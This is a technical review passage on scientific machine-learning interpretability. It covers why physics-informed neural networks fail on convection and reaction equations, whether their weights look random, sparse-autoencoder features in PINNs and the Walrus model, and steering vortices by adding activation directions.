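A low score doesn't guarantee the right solution, because training checks the equation only at certain points. Suppose those points lie on a grid with a row every 0.01 time units, and the true solution is multiplied by a factor g(t) that starts at 1 and falls smoothly to 0 before the second row. The residual is then g′(t) sin(x − βt), which is zero at every grid point, so the total penalty is zero. But the resulting function is zero from the second row onwards, so its error is nearly 100%.

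Real failures are less extreme. In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) found that PINNs solved the convection equation only when the convection coefficient, β, was small. At β = 30, the average error was 90%. They then trained the same kind of network at a low β and raised it in stages, starting each stage from the previous weights. This cut the error to 2%, so the network could represent the solution, but training directly at β = 30 had failed to find the right weights. They described the failed networks as stuck in a local minimum with a very high loss.

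Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) later revised this description in *FP64 is All You Need*, defining the failure as a residual close to zero with a large error. For ordinary PINNs on the convection equation, they report a loss of about 0.013 and an error of 76%. Their reaction example fits the definition less well, because its loss is 0.199. A network that outputs zero everywhere satisfies the reaction equation exactly, but with the initial condition that Krishnapriyan and colleagues used, the initial-condition term alone would add about 0.22 to its loss. The network in the reaction example seems to have satisfied the equation without matching the initial condition.

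Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to rounding. The usual training algorithm, L-BFGS, stops when its progress falls below a tolerance of about 0.0000001, which is close to the relative rounding error of 32-bit numbers. It can therefore stop too early on a long, nearly flat stretch of the loss. When they continued training a failed network with 64-bit numbers, the loss fell slightly and the error fell steeply. This is good evidence against a barrier between the failed network and the true solution.

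In *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone*, He and Yuan (2026) repeated the comparison with five random seeds per setting. The table gives the error of an ordinary PINN for each seed.

| Equation | 32-bit numbers | 64-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Convection, β = 50 | 1.005, 0.896, 0.806, 0.914, 0.800 | 0.080, 0.738, 0.077, 0.045, 0.052 |
| Reaction | 0.979, 0.979, 0.079, 0.980, 0.974 | 0.055, 0.065, 0.059, 0.064, 0.042 |

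He and Yuan count an error below 5% as a success, so switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raises the success rate only from zero to one in five on each equation. The errors themselves support Xu and colleagues more strongly, because nine of the ten 64-bit runs had errors of 8% or less, compared with one of the ten 32-bit runs.

Numerical precision doesn't fully explain these failures. A different network design failed on convection with all five seeds at both 32-bit and 64-bit precision. After He and Yuan added a penalty for disagreement between the network's overlapping predictions, it succeeded with two seeds at 32 bits and three at 64 bits.

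### Weights that look random

Tucny, Durve and Succi (2025), in *Is the end of Insight in sight?*, looked for traces of physics in the weights of a trained PINN. Their network predicts the velocity, pressure and stresses in a thin gas flowing around a regular array of cylinders, given a position and a measure of how thin the gas is. This gas is governed by the Boltzmann equation, which describes how the velocities of molecules change through movement and collisions. The network learned from simulations of that equation, with added penalties for violating conservation of mass and momentum. The training score did not include the Boltzmann equation itself.

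A conventional solver on a grid links each point mainly to its neighbours, so its matrix has a regular pattern and most of its entries are zero. Tucny and colleagues found no such structure in the network. The weights in its first and last deep layers followed bell-shaped distributions centred on zero, like random numbers. They conclude that the network and the solver reach the same result in largely different ways.

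The finding rules out a solver-like matrix of mostly zeros, but there was little reason to expect one. The network's hidden units don't correspond to points in space, and the network computes the flow at a given position directly instead of stepping a whole field forward in time.

Important structure in a weight matrix may also not show up in the distribution of its weights. Suppose a 100 × 100 matrix has random entries with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that it stretches no input by more than a factor of about 2. Choose a sign for each row and each column, then add 0.03 to each entry whose row and column signs match and subtract 0.03 from the rest. The matrix now stretches one direction by a factor of more than 3, but the standard deviation of its entries rises only to 0.104.

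Singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, would reveal this change. *Randomness and signal propagation in physics-informed neural networks (PINNs)* (2025) compares the singular values of a PINN's weight matrices with those of random matrices. The two sets were close for a viscous problem that the network had learned, and differed more for an inviscid problem that it had failed to learn. This is better evidence that a successful PINN's weights can look random. *Deep Neural Networks as Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2026) adds that weights from separate training runs are uncorrelated. We would expect this even if every run found the same solution in the same way, because the order of hidden units is arbitrary, like the order of an FNO's channels.

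### Sparse features in PINNs

Activations may have a recognisable structure even if the weights don't. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a weighted sum of directions, called features. A penalty keeps most of the coefficients in the sum at zero. Researchers hope that each feature has a meaning. They had already applied sparse autoencoders to neural operators and to graph networks for fluids, both of which learn from data. Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, applied them to PINNs.

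Patil and colleagues trained three PINNs on each of six equations and recorded the 128 activations of the last hidden layer at 20,000 points in space and time. Each autoencoder represented these activations with 512 features, of which 77 to 141 were active at a typical point. For each equation, they then looked for the features that correlated best with physical quantities such as slope, curvature and rate of change, which they calculated from an independent solution.

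| Equation | PINN error | Best-matched quantity | Correlation | Footprint minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2.5% | Steepness | 0.845 | −0.025 |
| Burgers | 20.7% | Amplitude | 0.785 | +0.005 |
| Allen–Cahn | 93.0% | Value of u | 0.675 | +0.043 |
| Convection, speed 1 | 26.6% | x − t | 0.841 | +0.049 |
| Convection, speed 30 | 95.1% | x − 30t | 0.943 | +0.125 |
| Schrödinger | 11.9% | Amplitude | 0.881 | −0.013 |

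The highest correlation comes from a network that failed almost completely. The exact solution at speed 30 depends only on x − 30t, and Patil and colleagues conclude that the network encodes this fundamental invariant despite its poor solution. A simpler explanation is that the correlated feature tracks time, which is one of the network's two inputs. If x runs from −1 to 1 and t from 0 to 1, the correlation between x − 30t and −t is 0.998. At speed 1, a feature that tracked only position, the other input, would have a correlation of 0.89 with x − t, which is higher than the one they found.

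Patil and colleagues checked the correlations by shuffling each physical quantity's values among the points, and the correlations fell sharply. But shuffling also destroys the quantity's smoothness, and two smooth patterns can correlate well even when they are unrelated. As with the energy probes, an untrained network would be a better control.

They also tested the features by intervention. For a feature with direction d and activation z at a given point, they replaced the layer's activations h with h − zd and recorded how the output changed. In two examples, the change was concentrated where the feature was active, which they present as mechanistic evidence. However, the output is a linear function of this layer, so the change always equals z times a fixed number. A map of the change therefore has the same shape as a map of the feature's activation, whatever the feature represents.

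The same algebra weakens the comparison with principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation. On the heat equation, 80% of a feature's effect fell within 17% of the domain on average, compared with 70% of the domain for a principal component. A sparse feature is inactive at many points, so its effect will usually be more concentrated. On three of the six equations, features from a simpler sparse method had effects concentrated in a smaller part of the domain than the autoencoder's features did.

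The last column of the table compares the features that best matched physical quantities with control features of similar activity. Patil and colleagues define a negative number as meaning that the matched features had a more concentrated effect. By that definition, the matched features did worse than the controls on four of the six equations, yet Patil and colleagues describe the positive numbers as successes. If the signs in the table are reversed by mistake, the matched features did better on those four equations and worse on the other two. Most of the differences are small either way.

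The features also changed when Patil and colleagues retrained the autoencoder on the same network. After they paired the features from two runs as closely as possible, the average cosine similarity was 0.35, compared with about 0.27 expected from pairing each of 512 random directions with its nearest match in another random set. The study shows that some activations vary similarly to the solution, but it doesn't identify a stable set of physical variables inside a PINN.

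### Adding and removing vortices in Walrus

Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, intervened on Walrus, whose output they could change over a whole rollout. They began with shear flows, in which layers of fluid slide past one another and may roll up into vortices. Their method has four steps:

1. Run Walrus on 18 simulations with vortices and 10 without.
2. Record the activations of the last of its 40 blocks, standardise them and average them within each group.
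3. Subtract one average from the other to get a "vortex direction".
4. In a new rollout, add a multiple α of this direction at every position and time step, then rescale the activations to their original overall size.

Subtracting the direction at increasing strength gradually removed the vortices from a flow that had two. This result alone could be misleading, because Walrus predicts the change from one frame to the next, and an intervention that merely suppressed all change would also leave the flow in its smooth starting state. Fear and colleagues therefore also added the direction to a smooth flow. Small values of α produced slight rotation, and values of about 0.4 to 0.5 produced well-formed vortices.

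Researchers made a diffusion direction from simulations in which a dye spreads quickly or slowly, and a speed direction from the same simulations sampled at different frame rates. Adding the speed direction made a vortex form earlier, and subtracting it delayed the vortex.

To use the directions on other systems, they averaged each one over all positions, which removed any information about where the original vortices had been.

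| System | Direction added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid heated from below | Vortex | Convection started earlier and grew larger, with extreme changes in pressure |
| Compressible gases | Vortex | More and larger rotating regions, especially along shock fronts |
| Compressible gases | Speed | Shock fronts moved faster |
| Reacting chemicals | Vortex | Moving spots turned into spirals |

Without the averaging, adding the vortex direction and subtracting it each increased convection in the heated fluid. In shear flow, subtracting the unaveraged direction inverted the pressure field, although weaker vortices should have flattened it. The unaveraged direction may partly just add a particular pattern at particular places.

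### A sparse autoencoder on the same model

If Walrus had a distinct internal variable for rotation, a sparse autoencoder might find it without contrasting groups of simulations. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) trained one on a middle block of Walrus in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, again using shear flows. The autoencoder represented 2,816 activations using 22,528 features, with 32 active at a time. Despite the title, they used no separate linear probes, and they didn't intervene on any features.

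To choose which of the many features to examine, they used enstrophy, the total squared vorticity (local rotation) of the flow. In one simulation, the best feature's total activation had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy over time. Shuffling the time steps gave a threshold of 0.30, but about 10% of all features exceeded it. In an unforced flow like this one, enstrophy falls steadily, so any feature that slowly strengthens or fades will correlate with it. The shuffled control is therefore too weak a test, as it was for the PINN features.

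Maps of the top features showed that some were active along one side of the boundary between two layers, or in the channels between boundaries. At an early time step, the same features were active in similar regions of two simulations with different viscosities. The match disappeared later, and a feature's pattern could change completely from one time step to the next. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald didn't find features that consistently identified vortices of similar shape.

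The study doesn't establish whether the fault lies with Walrus or with the method used to extract its features. It examined one layer, and a different layer or autoencoder might give cleaner features. Walrus's own errors may also contribute. Its one-step predictions looked identical to the simulation but had too little energy at medium scales and too much at small ones.

These results are consistent with the steering experiments, because the vortex direction comes from the last block and could combine hundreds of features from earlier blocks. Writing that direction as a sum of autoencoder features, and then removing those features one at a time, would connect the two studies.

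Rosenfeld and Sonnewald suggest building scientific models from simpler, more interpretable designs. Kumar, Bjorgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Courant*, took a step in this direction with a network whose predicted field is an exact sum of local contributions, each linked to a point in space. In a flow past a cylinder, the contributions followed moving structures. The decomposition shows which part of the network produced which part of the predicted flow, but not the rule governing how those parts of the flow move.

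### A visual pattern or a physical mechanism

Fear and colleagues suggest three ways steering Walrus could create a vortex. Steering might introduce a valid disturbance whose effects the model then simulates correctly, it might make the model simulate a modified but consistent physics, or it might just make the output look more like a vortex. They judged the results by eye and do not determine which explanation is right, though they say that steerable features increase confidence that such models learn genuine physical principles.

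The spirals in the chemical system favour the view that the direction represents a pattern, because that system has no fluid velocity and therefore no vorticity. Fear and colleagues suggest that the direction represents an abstract concept of rotation. This is possible, but a concept that covers both fluid vortices and chemical spirals describes their shape and not the different mechanisms that produce it.

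Conservation laws would give a sharper test. In a two-dimensional flow without outside forcing, vorticity can move and smooth out, but its maximum can't rise. A real vortex in the shear flow must therefore form from rotation already there. A researcher could steer Walrus for a few steps, stop, and check whether the maximum rises afterwards. The researcher could also calculate the residual of the fluid equations in the later frames, or give the steered frame to a conventional solver and compare the two continuations. Unsteered rollouts should serve as the baseline, since Park and colleagues' benchmark showed that they have errors too. Fear and colleagues report none of these measurements.

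The images from Fear and colleagues already allow a test of the diffusion direction. The two groups of simulations had the same viscosity and differed in how fast the dye spread. In the shear-flow equations, the velocity moves the dye, but the dye has no effect on the velocity or pressure, so changing only the dye's diffusion should not change either field. Adding the diffusion direction instead smoothed the velocity and enlarged the regions of low pressure. Under these equations, the smoother gradients are a sign that the direction represents a general blurring, or perhaps a higher viscosity, although Fear and colleagues count them as physically expected.

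Measuring how the effect changes with α would further separate these possibilities. Fear and colleagues show that larger values of α have visibly stronger effects, but a blurring pattern would also produce this result. Liao and Cao's test on Poseidon-B was stricter in this respect because they compared the change in output with the change in a measured energy. If steering raised the dye's diffusion rate, dye waves with half the wavelength would fade four times as fast, and one new diffusion rate would fit every wavelength. If the speed direction makes the simulated flow evolve faster, each steered frame should match a later frame of the unsteered rollout. Adding this direction in the compressible gases also produced rotating features along a shock front, which would be consistent with faster evolution only if the same features appear later in the unsteered rollout.
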